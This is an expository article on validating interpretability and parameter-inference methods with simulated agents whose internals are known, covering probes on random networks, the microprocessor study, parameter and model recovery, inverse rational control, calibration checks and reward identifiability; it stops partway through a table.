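# Testing interpretability and parameter-inference methods on simulated agents with known internals

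## What a testbed with known internals is, and why inference methods need one

A testbed with known internals is a simulated environment, with one or more agents, that researchers build to check a method's conclusions about an agent against its actual internals. An agent can be a few lines of code that choose between two slot machines, or a language model that answers questions. An inference method is any procedure that estimates an agent's internals from its behaviour or from the numbers it computes. Psychologists use such methods to estimate how fast a person learns from rewards, neuroscientists use them to work out what a population of neurons computes, and AI researchers use them to look for goals or rules that a network has learned in training.

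In most interpretability and parameter-inference work, the correct answer, or ground truth, is unavailable. Researchers can't directly observe a person's learning rate, and nobody has a list of the rules that a large network follows. A method's account of an agent can therefore sound reasonable without anything in it showing whether it is true. The builder of a testbed specifies how the agent works and records its internal values at every step of a run, so researchers can check the method's account against that record.

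### Plausible accounts of systems with nothing to find

In 2009 a group of neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recounts that the standard analysis of the time found places in the salmon's brain that predicted the emotional content of the photographs. The analysis made many comparisons without correcting for their number, so some were significant by chance. Everyone knew the ground truth, that the salmon was dead, so they could see that the result was wrong.

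The same mistake is easy to make with neural networks, because there is so much to look at inside them. For each input, a network computes many numbers, called activations. A probe is a small classifier or regression trained to predict a chosen variable from those activations. A feature is a direction in activation space that represents one property of the input or the computation. A circuit is the subset of the network's components and connections that carries out a given computation.

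A probe can pick up information that the network never uses, so researchers also run interventions, in which they change an internal value during a run and check whether behaviour changes as predicted. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025), a review of research on how networks compute, gives the example of a language model completing "the capital of France is". The experimenter copies in activations from a run on the same sentence about Italy. If the answer changes from Paris to Rome, the copied activations affect which city the model names. The swap gives no information about what both runs share, such as the fact that the answer is a city.

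*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports a computer version of the salmon test on BERT, an early language model. The task was to read from BERT's activations whether a film review was favourable. Probes on every layer of the trained model did much better than guessing, which many readers would take as evidence that BERT had learned to represent sentiment. The experimenters then trained the same kind of probe on 100 copies of BERT with random weights. They computed

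p = (1 + k) / (100 + 1),

where k is the number of random copies on which the probe scored at least as well as on the trained model. By this test no layer of the trained BERT differed significantly from the random copies, although the later layers pulled further ahead of them. BERT may still represent sentiment. But the probe's accuracy was no evidence of learning, because much the same accuracy came from networks that had learned nothing.

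Random networks are a useful but limited check because the only ground truth they provide is that they contain no learned mechanism. A method could pass by reporting no mechanism in random networks and still describe a real mechanism wrongly. Researchers often check one method's description against another's. If the descriptions conflict, at least one is wrong, but they could also agree only because the methods share a bias. Testing whether a method describes a mechanism correctly requires a system whose mechanism the experimenter already knows.

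### The microprocessor study

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, treated a simulated computer chip, the MOS 6502, as a brain and three games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, as its behaviours. The 6502 and the near-identical 6507 ran the Apple I, the Commodore 64 and the Atari Video Game System. A team called Visual6502 had removed the casing from real chips, photographed the silicon through a microscope and traced the wiring of 3,510 transistors accurately enough for a simulation of the chip to run old games. Jonas and Kording simulated ten seconds of each game. The simulator was too slow for anyone to play and had no working game controls, so the data cover only the games starting up.

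Engineers can describe this chip completely. It fetches an instruction from memory and decodes it, which switches on other parts, such as the registers, which hold a byte each, or the arithmetic unit, which adds and subtracts. The result goes back to a register or to memory, and the cycle starts again. The arithmetic unit contains adders made of logic gates, which are made of transistors. Jonas and Kording wanted to know whether the usual tools of neuroscience would lead an analyst towards that description.

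The first analysis applied a clustering algorithm to the chip's wiring diagram. The algorithm sorted the transistors around three registers into "types", much as neuroscientists sort cells, and some types matched real roles, such as holding a value between clock ticks. But the chip has only one physical kind of transistor, and the clusters mixed local with global structure.

Jonas and Kording next tried lesions, the oldest kind of intervention in brain research. They disabled each transistor in turn by forcing it permanently on, then checked whether each of the three games still drew its first frame. Disabling any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games, while disabling any one of another 186 stopped exactly one. Those 186 transistors carry out small general operations, such as a step in an addition, that one game's start-up code happened to need and the others did not. An analyst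 without the circuit diagram might wrongly conclude that a transistor whose loss stopped only *Donkey Kong* was specific to that game.

Recordings of the chip's activity were no more informative. A few transistors switched at rates that depended strongly on the brightness of the last pixel on the screen, much as some neurons in the visual system respond to light. Jonas and Kording present five such transistors, none of which directly helps set that brightness. Pairs of transistors showed very weak correlations while large groups showed strong ones, a pattern that neuroscientists also find in neural recordings. Activity averaged over regions of the chip showed rhythms similar to brain waves, but these rhythms are a side effect of the chip's computation.

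The most instructive result came from Granger causality, which draws an arrow from one signal to another when the first signal's past helps predict the second's future. Some arrows were correct, such as those from the registers to the accumulator, which holds intermediate results. But in *Donkey Kong* the technique linked two parts of the decoder that work independently, and in *Pitfall* it missed the accumulator's influence on the registers. True and false arrows looked alike on the diagram, so Jonas and Kording could tell them apart only because they already knew how the processor worked.

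Finally, Jonas and Kording reduced the activity of all the transistors to six underlying signals and compared these with 25 signals whose purpose they knew. One of the six tracked the chip's clock, another tracked the same clock in opposite phase, and another tracked the switch between reading and writing memory. These matches are real, but they don't explain how the chip fetches and decodes instructions or adds numbers. Jonas and Kording also chose the number six by hand because it gave the most interpretable results. An analyst of real brain data could easily do the same without noticing that this favours results that fit a neat explanation.

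In Science News' *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain*, the neuroscientist Anthony Zador credited the study with saying openly what most thoughtful people in the field already believed, while Terrence Sejnowski called the comparison "provocative, but misleading", since brains differ from processors in a great many ways. Jonas and Kording grant the differences but reply that many of them should make the chip easier to analyse than a brain, because it is small and deterministic, it has one type of part, and an experimenter can change anything in it.

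Sejnowski's objection is strongest when a method relies on something that brains have and chips lack. For such cases, Lindsay (2022) sensibly proposes in *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks* that a test system need not work like the brain but must not violate the tool's assumptions. The objection is weaker as a defense of the methods' positive findings. A procedure that identifies a *Donkey Kong* transistor in a chip can produce an equally misleading result in another system, where the analyst will have no circuit diagram to reveal the error.

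As a test, the study has two gaps. First, Jonas and Kording gave no score. They judged that the results fell well short of a satisfying understanding, but another reader could apply a different standard. Second, they already knew how the chip worked. Prior knowledge usually makes a method look better, so the poor results are more telling. However, Jonas and Kording also describe their aim as checking the naive use of these tools, and a more persistent analyst might have got further. They say that the lesions would have meant more if they had controlled exactly which code the chip was running, and that anyone who already suspected that the chip contained adders could have searched for them.

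### The test in five steps

Later testbeds close both gaps with a fixed procedure. *Decoding behavior with minimal and interpretable agent models* gives a very small example, an agent that does arithmetic.

1. Fix the internals. The agent has a counter that starts at zero. It chooses between two actions, A and B. Action A brings back a random digit from 0 to 4, action B a digit from 6 to 9, and the agent adds the digit to the counter. After a random first move it takes A when the counter is even and B when it is odd.
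2. Run the agent and log everything. The example uses 50 runs of 100 steps.
3. Hide the log. The method receives the sequences of actions and digits, and no information about how the agent or its environment works.
4. Infer. Here the method fits a finite-state controller, a model with a handful of internal states that determine the next action and change with each observation.
5. Score the answer against the hidden truth. A controller with three states reproduced the agent's decision process perfectly.

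The task needs exactly three states: one for the random start, one for even and one for odd. The answer correctly omits the running total, because an agent that kept only the parity would behave identically. Even in a case this small, the builder must decide before scoring which differences from the original count as errors.

When the score is poor, the builder can investigate why, but someone using the method on an unfamiliar agent cannot. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* separates several causes that people often conflate. The estimate may be noisy, in which case more runs will improve it. The method may assume a kind of agent that differs from the real one (misspecification), so even its best answer fits badly. Several answers may fit the data equally well, however much data there is (non-identifiability). Or the method may measure one quantity while its user makes a claim about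 another, as when somebody reads a variable from a network's activations and concludes that the network uses it.

### What the method is supposed to find

What counts as a correct answer depends on the target. The simplest target is an internal parameter, a fixed quantity that shapes behaviour. Take a simulated gambler who keeps an estimate V of what a slot machine pays and, after each payout r, moves it by

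V ← V + α(r − V).

With a learning rate α of 0.3, the gambler's estimate rises from 0 to 0.3 after a payout of 1, and to 0.51 after another. The inference method has to recover α from the gambler's choices and the payouts, and its error is the difference between the value it returns and 0.3.

An internal state changes during the run, so the method has to estimate it correctly over and over. *Learning to select computations in recurrent neural circuits* describes a recurrent network that gathers noisy evidence about the value of several items and carries a set of activations forward from step to step. The experimenters trained linear decoders to read from those activations how much the agent should expect each item to be worth and how certain it should be. These reference values came from Bayesian inference, so they are the beliefs of an ideal reasoner with the same evidence, and a network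 that reasons less than ideally would encode different estimates.

The hardest target is the mechanism, the steps by which the agent gets from input to output. Sharkey and colleagues cite a small network that learned modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces. The network used a method based on Fourier transforms, where a person might use simple carries, and researchers recognised the method only in retrospect. Correct answers could not have revealed it, so testing a claimed mechanism requires checking intermediate steps or the effects of an intervention.

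### Where the ground truth comes from

Testbed builders can get an agent with known internals in four ways. The more realistic the agent is, the less certain they are of its internals.

Writing the internals by hand gives the most certainty. Examples include the arithmetic agent and a toy network whose weights a researcher has set one by one. Sharkey and colleagues mention a circuit-finding tool that its developers checked on a simple handwritten model running a known algorithm. But this approach only works for small systems, and builders tend to write mechanisms that people find easy to think of.

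Larger examples come from compilers, which translate a short program into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. The resulting network carries out the program exactly. But its weights come from a translation rule rather than training, so a method that works on them may still work poorly on the messier weights that training produces.

Builders can also train a network to match a program. In interchange intervention training, they run the network on two inputs, copy an internal value from one run into the other, and adjust the weights until the output changes as the program's output would if they swapped the corresponding variable. The weights are learned, as in an ordinary network, but the guarantee that the network matches the program is weaker. It covers only the swaps the trainers tried, and only as far as the match succeeded.

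The most realistic option is to fine-tune an existing language model, training it further on chosen examples until it has a particular trait, such as a secret rule or an odd preference. Researchers call the result a model organism. The term comes from biology, where it refers to species that many laboratories study, such as the fruit fly, and Sharkey and colleagues keep to that older sense when they ask which networks the field should share. The trainers know which trait they trained for and can check that the model shows it, but they don't know where in the network it sits or what form it takes there. They therefore have the ground truth to check whether an investigator has named the right trait, but not whether a claim about the circuit behind it is correct.

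### Everything logged, nothing labelled

Most trained networks fit none of these four cases. An experimenter can record and alter any activation and still have no description of the algorithm to compare a method's answer with. Lindsay regards this ignorance as an advantage. She argues that analysts who know the answer may drift towards it and credit the method, and that test systems simple enough to label favour methods that find the simple mechanisms people already expect. She would have the analyst turn each finding into a prediction, test it on the network and keep the finding only if the prediction holds. Her worry about drifting is a good reason to hide the log from whoever runs the method. The experiments she proposes can refute an account, but several accounts may fit the same results, and an unlabelled network has no record that would show which is right.

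A simulated world is a partial substitute for known internals, because the true state of the world is available even when the agent's internal state is unknown. *Inductive biases of neural network modularity in spatial navigation* decoded the locations of simulated navigators from their recorded activity and used the distance between decoded and true location to measure how accurate the agents' beliefs were. The distance was small for every agent under the training conditions. A large distance would be harder to interpret, since the agent could be lost or the decoder could have misread an agent that represented its position accurately. One way to distinguish these cases is to alter the decoded location inside the network and see whether the agent then steers as if it were somewhere else.

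## Recovering an agent's parameters from its behaviour

Altering a location inside a network requires access to its activations. Psychologists who study people usually have only a record of choices, from which they estimate internal parameters such as the learning rate. They check these estimates with parameter recovery, in which they simulate an agent with parameters they have set, fit a model to its behaviour, and compare the fitted values with the true ones.

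### A learner with two slot machines

The standard example is the two-armed bandit, a choice between two slot machines that pay out with different, unknown probabilities. The learner works like the simulated gambler described earlier, but keeps a separate estimate Q for each machine. After a payout r, it updates only the estimate for the machine it chose, Q ← Q + α(r − Q). The learning rate α determines how much weight earlier payouts keep. *Computational modelling of social cognition and behaviour* (Lockwood and Klein-Flügge, 2020) illustrates this with a learner that relies almost entirely on its latest payout when α = 0.9, but still gives some weight to payouts from several trials back when α = 0.2.

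The learner turns its estimates into a choice with the softmax rule. For two machines, the probability of picking machine 1 is

P(1) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(Q₁ − Q₂))).

The parameter β, called the inverse temperature, sets how consistently the learner follows its estimates. At β = 0 it chooses either machine with equal probability, and as β grows it chooses the machine with the higher estimate more often.

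An analyst who wants to recover α and β has the choices and payouts. For any candidate pair of values, the analyst can replay the payouts, compute both estimates at every trial, and find the probability that this candidate gave to the choice the learner made. The product of these probabilities over all trials is the likelihood, and the maximum-likelihood estimate is the pair that makes it largest. A product of hundreds of probabilities is too small for a computer to handle precisely, so analysts add up logarithms instead:

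log L(α, β) = Σₜ log P(choice at trial t | earlier choices and payouts, α, β).

A search algorithm then looks for the highest value. It can get stuck on a local peak, so analysts often start it from several points and keep the best result.

Recovery can be difficult even when the model is exactly right, as the first few trials show. Suppose both estimates start at 0.5 and machine 1 pays 1. A learner with α = 0.2 and β = 3 raises Q₁ to 0.6 and picks machine 1 again with probability 0.574. A learner with α = 0.1 and β = 6 raises Q₁ only to 0.55, but its probability is also 0.574 because it responds twice as strongly to the difference between the estimates. If machine 1 keeps paying, the two learners' choice probabilities diverge slowly.

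| Rewards in a row from machine 1 | P(1) with α = 0.2, β = 3 | P(1) with α = 0.1, β = 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.574 | 0.574 |
| 2 | 0.632 | 0.639 |
| 5 | 0.733 | 0.774 |
| 10 | 0.792 | 0.876 |

While the learners' value estimates have changed only a little, their choices depend almost entirely on the product αβ, which is 0.6 for both. After a long run of rewards, Q₁ is close to 1 whatever the learning rate, so the choices depend on β alone. An analyst therefore needs trials from both phases to estimate α and β separately.

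The analyst also needs many trials. About 29,000 choices made after the second reward would be needed, on average, before the data favoured the first learner in the table over the second by 20 to 1. With choices made after ten rewards in a row, about 110 would be enough. In a short run, the wrong parameters can even fit better. If the learner with α = 0.2 and β = 3 picks machine 1 three times and is rewarded each time, its choices have a likelihood of 0.181 under its own parameters and 0.183 under the other learner's. More data solves this problem because the two learners behave differently in the long run, but it cannot distinguish between parameters that produce identical behaviour, as some do.

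### A thousand simulated learners

Wilson and Collins (2019), in *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data*, tested parameter recovery on this type of learner. Their machines paid out with probabilities 0.2 and 0.8, each learner made 1,000 choices, and both estimates started at zero. They drew α uniformly between 0 and 1 and β from the exponential distribution Exp(10), simulated the learner, and fitted both parameters by maximum likelihood. They repeated this 1,000 times with new values.

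The fitted values agreed fairly well with the true ones overall. Recovery of β was best between 1 and 10 and worse outside that range. Errors of more than 0.25 in the fitted learning rate, α, were also more common when β was very low or very high. This is expected under the softmax rule. A learner with β near zero chooses almost at random, so its choices reveal very little about what it has learned. A learner with a very high β nearly always picks the machine with the higher estimate, so raising β further barely changes its choices.

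These failures matter only if real participants' parameter values fall where recovery is poor. If people's fitted β values lie between 1 and 10, poor recovery at 40 is harmless. Wilson and Collins therefore advise researchers to simulate the range of values fitted to real data, or the range in earlier studies if they have no data yet. They also advise plotting true against fitted values, because a single correlation coefficient can hide a region where recovery fails, and a wide range of simulated values can inflate the coefficient.

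Another of their checks uses only the fitted parameters. If the experimenter drew α and β independently but the fitted values are correlated, the two parameters are trading off against each other, as in the table above. In data from people, the same trade-off could be mistaken for a psychological finding, for example that fast learners choose more erratically.

Recovery can also suffer when the model omits a mechanism that the researcher is not studying. Wilson and Collins simulated learners with a built-in preference for one side, then fitted models with and without a term for that preference. Including the term greatly improved recovery of both α and β, because a model without it fits the steady preference as noise.

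Poor recovery means there is either a bug in the code, which Wilson and Collins say is fairly likely in their experience, or too little data for the model. Successful recovery shows only that the experiment could measure α if people learned in the way the model assumes. The same equations produced and analysed the data, and Wilson and Collins warn that this is the best case anyone could hope for, since the process behind human choices is probably much more complex than any model of it. To test whether people do learn this way, researchers have to compare models.

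### Recovering the model as well as its parameters

Model recovery tests model selection in the same way. The experimenter simulates data from each candidate model, fits every candidate to every dataset, and counts how often the selected model is the one that produced the data. The counts form a confusion matrix with a row for each true model and a column for each selected model. Perfect recovery puts every case on the diagonal.

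Wilson and Collins did this with five models of the bandit player. One presses buttons at random, perhaps with a bias. Another usually repeats a choice that paid and abandons one that did not. The remaining three are the value learner described above, a "choice kernel" that tends to repeat its recent choices regardless of payout, and a combination of the value learner with the choice kernel. A model with more parameters can nearly always fit a given dataset better, so they scored each fit with the Bayesian information criterion,

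BIC = −2 log L + k log T,

where L is the highest likelihood the model reaches, k is its number of parameters and T is the number of trials. The lowest score wins. With 1,000 trials each extra parameter costs 6.9 points, so the combined model, which has four parameters, starts 20.7 points behind the random one, which has one.

That handicap had a large effect when the simulated players were noisy. In 100 repetitions, the procedure always identified the random player correctly, but it recognised the combined model only 30% of the time. When Wilson and Collins added 1 to every inverse temperature, which makes choices less noisy, the models became much easier to distinguish. A confusion matrix therefore applies only to the parameter values used in the simulations.

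The matrix gives the probability that a model wins if it produced the data, but researchers with real data know which model won and usually want the probability that it produced the data. Wilson and Collins convert one into the other with Bayes' rule, treating all five models as equally likely beforehand, and call the result the inversion matrix. In the noisy setting, the inversion matrix shows the reverse pattern. If the random model wins, the probability that it produced the data is only 54%, because it also wins on many datasets from noisy learners, whereas the probability is 97% if the combined model wins.

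These percentages hold only if one of the five models is the right one. A model can fit the data better than all its rivals and still miss the behaviour that matters, as in a case Wilson and Collins describe from work by Palminteri and colleagues. The data came from a value learner in a task where the good and bad options swap places partway through. A choice kernel fitted these data better than the rule of repeating paid choices, because the learner tended to repeat itself. But the choice kernel ignores payouts, so when the experimenters simulated it with its fitted parameters, its choices did not adapt to the swap. Experimenters can catch this kind of error, which the score alone does not reveal, by simulating the winning model and comparing its behaviour with the original data.

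Researchers now routinely run these checks before they analyse data from people. In *Automatic value learning results in counterproductive human behavior*, Ben-Artzi, Pereg and colleagues (2026) tested whether people learn from features they know are irrelevant. Participants chose between coloured items. Only colour predicted reward, but the model also allowed choices to depend on screen location. A parameter λ set the balance, from 1 (colour only) to 0 (location only). In simulations, the researchers could distinguish the full model from a version with λ fixed at 1, and they recovered λ well.

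They then added a check that doesn't depend on fitting the model. On some trials neither colour from the previous trial was on offer, so the previous reward should not have affected which side people chose. Simulated agents with lower λ returned to a rewarded side more often on these trials, and people did so too, by about four percentage points. Because this pattern is visible in the raw choices, the fitted λ is less likely to be a by-product of the model's other assumptions.

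### Agents with a mistaken picture of their task

An analyst with the right α can reconstruct the bandit learner's estimates exactly from its choices and payouts. Many agents, however, act on beliefs about things they cannot see, and they may be wrong about how their world works. Inverse rational control, a family of methods for studying such agents, assumes that the agent is rational but possibly mistaken. The agent takes the best actions for the task as it understands it, and these look like errors to an outside observer when the real task is different.

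The experimenter knows the world's parameters φ and tries to infer the parameters θ that the agent uses to plan. These include the agent's assumptions about the world and its own costs and rewards. The experimenter searches for the θ that makes the agent's observed actions most probable. Inferring assumptions and preferences together is generally ill-posed, because either could explain an odd action. To make the problem tractable, the experimenter assumes that the agent knows the structure of the task and is wrong only about its parameter values.

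In *Inverse Rational Control*, Wu, Schrater and Pitkow (2018) tested the idea on a simulated forager with two food boxes. Food appeared and disappeared in each box at fixed rates, and a colour on the box gave an unreliable hint about whether food was there. The agent could wait, walk between boxes, or press a button to open one. Wu and colleagues gave it wrong assumptions. In the first box, for example, food appeared at a rate of 0.15 per time step and disappeared at 0.05, but the agent assumed rates of 0.2 and 0.1. It also assumed the colours were more informative than they were. A portion of food was worth a reward of 1, and the agent lost 0.3 for each button press and 0.2 for each step of travel.

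The experimenters gave their algorithm 5,000 time steps of the agent's actions and the hints and food it had seen, but not its beliefs. The algorithm starts with a guess at θ and works out which beliefs the agent probably held at each step. It then adjusts θ to make the agent's actions more probable given those beliefs, and repeats the process with the new θ.

The estimates came close to the agent's true parameters, and the reconstructed beliefs about food correlated strongly with the beliefs in the log. The remaining errors resemble the trade-off between α and β. Wu and colleagues describe a mismatch in which food appears faster and vanishes more slowly, offset by a larger penalty for pressing the button. An agent that expects more food but faces a larger penalty for pressing opens the boxes about as often. They also built a second agent from the fitted parameters, and it behaved much like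 the original. Because such errors can cancel out, similar behaviour is weaker evidence of correct parameters than a direct comparison with the log.

The foraging method divides beliefs into a limited number of levels, which requires too much computation in a continuous world. *Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics* (Daptardar, Schrater and Pitkow, 2019) extends the method to a task that neuroscientists use with animals in virtual reality. A "firefly" flashes briefly on the ground, and the agent must steer to where it was and stop there. Without landmarks, the agent must track its position from noisy signals of its own speed, and its uncertainty grows as it moves.

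Solving such a task for a single θ takes a long training run, and a search would need a new run for every candidate. Daptardar and colleagues instead trained neural networks once, with θ as an extra input, so that the same networks give near-optimal actions for any θ in the range. To fit an agent, they adjusted θ until the networks' actions matched the agent's. The true parameters fell within the 95% confidence intervals in almost all cases, both in a version of the task with movement along a line and in the full version on a plane. The estimated beliefs about the firefly's position closely followed the agent's logged beliefs.

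An animal's senses add noise that the experimenter can't record. Daptardar and colleagues filled in the most probable sensations. In a second paper, *Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics*, Kwon, Schrater and colleagues (2020) instead averaged over 50 simulated sequences of what the agent might have perceived. From 500 pursuits of a firefly, each 5 to 15 time points long, they recovered parameters close to the true values. With more data, the likelihood surface became smoother and its peak moved closer to the true values. They didn't compare their method with others, saying that none existed for continuous tasks of this kind.

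In these tests, the experimenters had logged the simulated agent's beliefs, so they could check the reconstruction moment by moment, which nobody can do with an animal. But in the firefly studies, the simulated agents came from the same family of trained agents that the method searches. If the networks' actions are slightly worse than optimal, the simulated agent makes the same errors and the fit accounts for them perfectly, whereas a monkey's errors would be different. Daptardar and colleagues acknowledge that a good fit does not show that a real animal belongs to their class of models. They suggest widening the class where necessary, though this would require more computation and make interpretation harder.

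### Mapping where recovery fails

Most recovery exercises report how well a method does over a spread of parameter values. Ostwald, Bruckner and colleagues (2026), in *On Agentic Behavioral Modeling*, laid the true values out on a grid, which makes it possible to see where recovery fails. Their simulated participants judge which of two striped patches, left or right, has the higher contrast. The agent perceives the contrast difference c with some sensory noise σ and a possible bias η, and decides "right" if the result is above zero. Its hand then presses the wrong button with probability τ, the action noise. The probability of a "right" response is therefore

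P(right) = (1 − τ) Φ((c + η)/σ) + τ [1 − Φ((c + η)/σ)],

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns the strength of the signal relative to the noise into a probability.

They used nine values for each parameter, which gave 81 true settings for the two-parameter model without bias and 729 for the three-parameter full model. For each setting they simulated 59 datasets of 300 trials, to match the number of people in their experiment and the number of trials each person completed. They fitted each dataset with the full model, the model without bias and a model that responds at random.

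Model comparison identified the right model well up to an action noise of about 0.35. Above that level, it favoured the random model even on data generated by the other two. It correctly selected the simpler model when the full model's bias was zero, but often also selected it when the bias was small and the sensory noise was high.

Without action noise, the fits recovered sensory noise and bias reliably, though estimates of sensory noise got worse once it exceeded about 0.7. At τ = 0.5, the fits could not recover either parameter, because the formula then gives 0.5 regardless of what the agent perceives.

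Between these extremes, the fits partly confused the two kinds of noise. They are easiest to tell apart on easy trials. When the contrast difference is at its maximum (c = 1), an unbiased agent with σ = 0.2 almost never misperceives it, so errors can be attributed to action noise. With σ = 0.9, sensory noise alone causes errors on 13% of these trials, so they no longer separate the two sources. As a result, the fits overestimated low and moderate values of action noise when sensory noise was highest.

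A map like this helps in judging the estimates from human data. For people whom either of the non-random models fitted best, the estimates of sensory noise lay between 0.1 and 0.6, with one outlier at 0.8. Almost all of these fell within the region where recovery had worked when action noise was low. Claims about individuals need more caution, because the recovery plots show averages over 59 datasets, and an average can be accurate even when the estimates for single participants vary widely.

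### Testing the stated uncertainty

The recovery tests so far compare a best estimate with the true value. Many methods also produce uncertainty estimates, which can be wrong even when the best estimate is good. The 95% intervals in the firefly study contained the true value in almost all cases, which is reassuring but doesn't rule out that the intervals were too wide.

Bayesian methods express uncertainty as a probability distribution. The analyst starts with a prior, which describes how plausible each parameter value is before any data, and updates it with the data to get a posterior, which describes how plausible each value is afterwards. *Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration* (Talts, Betancourt and colleagues, 2018) explains why it is misleading to test these methods by picking one true value, simulating data from it, and checking whether the posterior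 covers it.

A variant of their example has a true value of 0, a prior centred on 0 with variance 1, and a single measurement whose noise also has variance 1. If by bad luck the measurement is 3, the correct posterior has mean 1.5 and standard deviation 0.71, so its 95% interval runs from 0.1 to 2.9 and excludes the true value. If a programming error sets both variances to 10, the posterior mean is still 1.5, but the interval runs from −2.9 to 5.9 and contains the true value, so the faulty program appears to work better than the correct one.

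Repeating the test many times at the same true value would not fully solve the problem. *Bayesian Workflow* (2020) points out that a correct posterior is calibrated only on average over the prior and may be miscalibrated for any particular true value. Simulation-based calibration therefore draws a new true value from the prior for each test.

1. Draw true values of α and β from the prior.
2. Simulate a learner with those values and record its choices and payouts.
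3. Run the inference method on the record and draw a number of samples from its posterior, say nine.
4. Count how many of the nine sampled values of α lie below the true α. This count, from 0 to 9, is the rank of the truth.
5. Repeat the whole procedure, say 1,000 times, and plot the ranks in a histogram. Do the same for β.

If the method is exact, the histogram should be flat. Given the recorded data, the true α and the nine samples are ten draws from the same distribution, so the true α is equally likely to take any of the ten ranks. Each bar should hold about 100 of the 1,000 ranks, and with chance variation roughly 99% of bars will fall between 75 and 125.

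If the histogram isn't flat, its shape indicates what has gone wrong. If the method is overconfident, its posteriors are too narrow and the truth often falls outside the whole set of samples, so ranks pile up at 0 and 9 and the histogram is U-shaped. If the posteriors are too wide, the truth tends to sit in the middle of the samples and the histogram has a hump. A slope indicates bias. For example, when the samples are too low on average, the truth ranks too high. Talts and colleagues warn that spikes at the two ends can also appear when successive samples resemble one another, as they do with many common algorithms.

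A method that ignores the data and returns samples from the prior will still pass this test. The true parameters are also drawn from the prior, so their rank among the samples is uniformly distributed. Modrák, Moon and colleagues (2022) showed in *Simulation-Based Calibration Checking for Bayesian Computation* that this problem results from ranking only the parameters. Many researchers had thought it was an inherent limit of the procedure.

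Modrák and colleagues address this by ranking a quantity that also depends on the data, and they recommend the likelihood. For the bandit, the experimenter computes the probability of the recorded choices under the true α and β and under each sampled pair, then ranks the true pair's value among the rest. If the method has ignored the data, its samples are random draws from the prior, which usually explain the learner's choices less well than the true parameters do. The true pair then ranks near the top far too often, and the histogram slopes. An exact method still gives a flat histogram. Modrák and colleagues also show that, in principle, a suitable choice of such quantities can expose any error in a posterior.

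When a test fails, the error could be in the simulator, the model code or the algorithm, and the result doesn't show which. The test also doesn't check whether real people learn in the way the model assumes, so passing it isn't evidence that they do. The procedure takes a lot of computation because the method has to run again on every simulated dataset.

### Methods that are too sure of themselves

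Calibration matters most for models that are easy to simulate but too complex to write down a likelihood for. Many simulation-based inference methods, which are designed for such models, train a neural network on many simulated pairs of parameters and data so that it can produce an approximate posterior for new data. Hermans, Delaunoy and colleagues (2021), in *A Trust Crisis In Simulation-Based Inference?*, tested the main algorithms of the time on a range of benchmark problems.

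They measured expected coverage by drawing parameter values from the prior, simulating data from them, and counting how often a method's 95% credible region contained the true values. They did the same for other levels. Coverage below 95% for that region means the method is overconfident. This check is closely related to the rank test, which in effect checks the coverage of many intervals at once.

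Hermans and colleagues found that every algorithm they tested could produce overconfident posteriors. The algorithms included methods that use networks to estimate the posterior, the likelihood or a ratio between probabilities, and an older method, approximate Bayesian computation, which keeps the parameter values whose simulated data resemble the real data. These algorithms aren't necessarily overconfident on every problem, but a researcher can't assume that their intervals are reliable on a new one.

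*Towards Reliable Simulation-based Inference* (2026), which includes a later version of the same study, argues that a posterior that is too narrow is worse than one that is too wide. It starts from Karl Popper's view that science advances by ruling out false hypotheses. A posterior that is too wide rules out too little, which wastes data, but one that is too narrow can rule out the truth. Since no approximation will be perfect, developers should aim for methods that tend to make the posterior too wide rather than too narrow.

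The argument is persuasive for a researcher who wants to exclude explanations, but a method can be cautious without being informative. A method that returns the prior has perfect expected coverage and excludes nothing that was plausible beforehand. Reports of coverage therefore also need a measure of how much the data narrowed the method's estimates, such as the width of its intervals.

Hermans and colleagues found that combining the posteriors of several separately trained networks gave more reliable results. Where the networks disagree, the combined posterior is wider than most of the individual ones, which reduced the overconfidence but didn't remove it. Their benchmarks predate some newer generative methods, including those based on score matching, so they don't measure how well calibrated those methods are.

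Coverage and rank tests both average over the prior, so they can hide a failure on the dataset that a researcher has collected. Säilynoja, Schmitt and colleagues (2025) adapted the calibration test in *Posterior SBC* to check whether inference works conditional on the observed data. They demonstrated it on three models, including a neuroscience model that they fitted with neural networks. For a bandit study whose participants all have a β between 2 and 5, this kind of check is more relevant than good average performance over β values that no participant has.

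## When different internals produce the same behaviour

More data can separate a bandit learner's α from its β, but it can't distinguish between internals that produce identical behaviour. A quantity is identifiable if unlimited data would determine its true value. A testbed builder needs to know which internals are identifiable before scoring a method, because any method can only guess between answers that fit the data equally well.

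The best-studied case is the reward function, which assigns a number to each outcome. Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer it from a policy, which gives the agent's probability of taking each action in each state. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) states that if two reward functions lead to exactly the same expert behaviour, no number of demonstrations can distinguish them.

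### Two reward functions, one policy

The agents in this literature maximise discounted reward, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. One way to change the reward function without changing behaviour is potential shaping. Pick any number Φ(s) for each state s, called its potential, and for every step from s to s′ set

R′ = R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

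Along any path, the added terms cancel except for −Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state. This is because the step into a state adds γ times its potential, and the next step subtracts that potential, discounted by one more factor of γ. Every plan from the same start therefore changes in value by the same amount, so the best plan does not change.

The same reasoning applies to agents that make mistakes. Let Q(s, a) be the discounted reward the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and acts optimally afterwards. A softmax agent chooses actions with probabilities that depend only on the differences between these values. Shaping lowers every action value in state s by the same Φ(s), so the probabilities don't change either.

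A world with two states, A and B, shows how large the change can be. In each state the agent can stay or move to the other. The discount factor is 0.9, the true reward is 1 for staying in B and 0 otherwise, and the potentials are Φ(A) = 0 and Φ(B) = 10.

| Step | True reward | Shaped reward | Q, true reward | Q, shaped reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in A | 0 | 0 + 0 − 0 = 0 | 8.1 | 8.1 |
| A to B | 0 | 0 + 9 − 0 = 9 | 9 | 9 |
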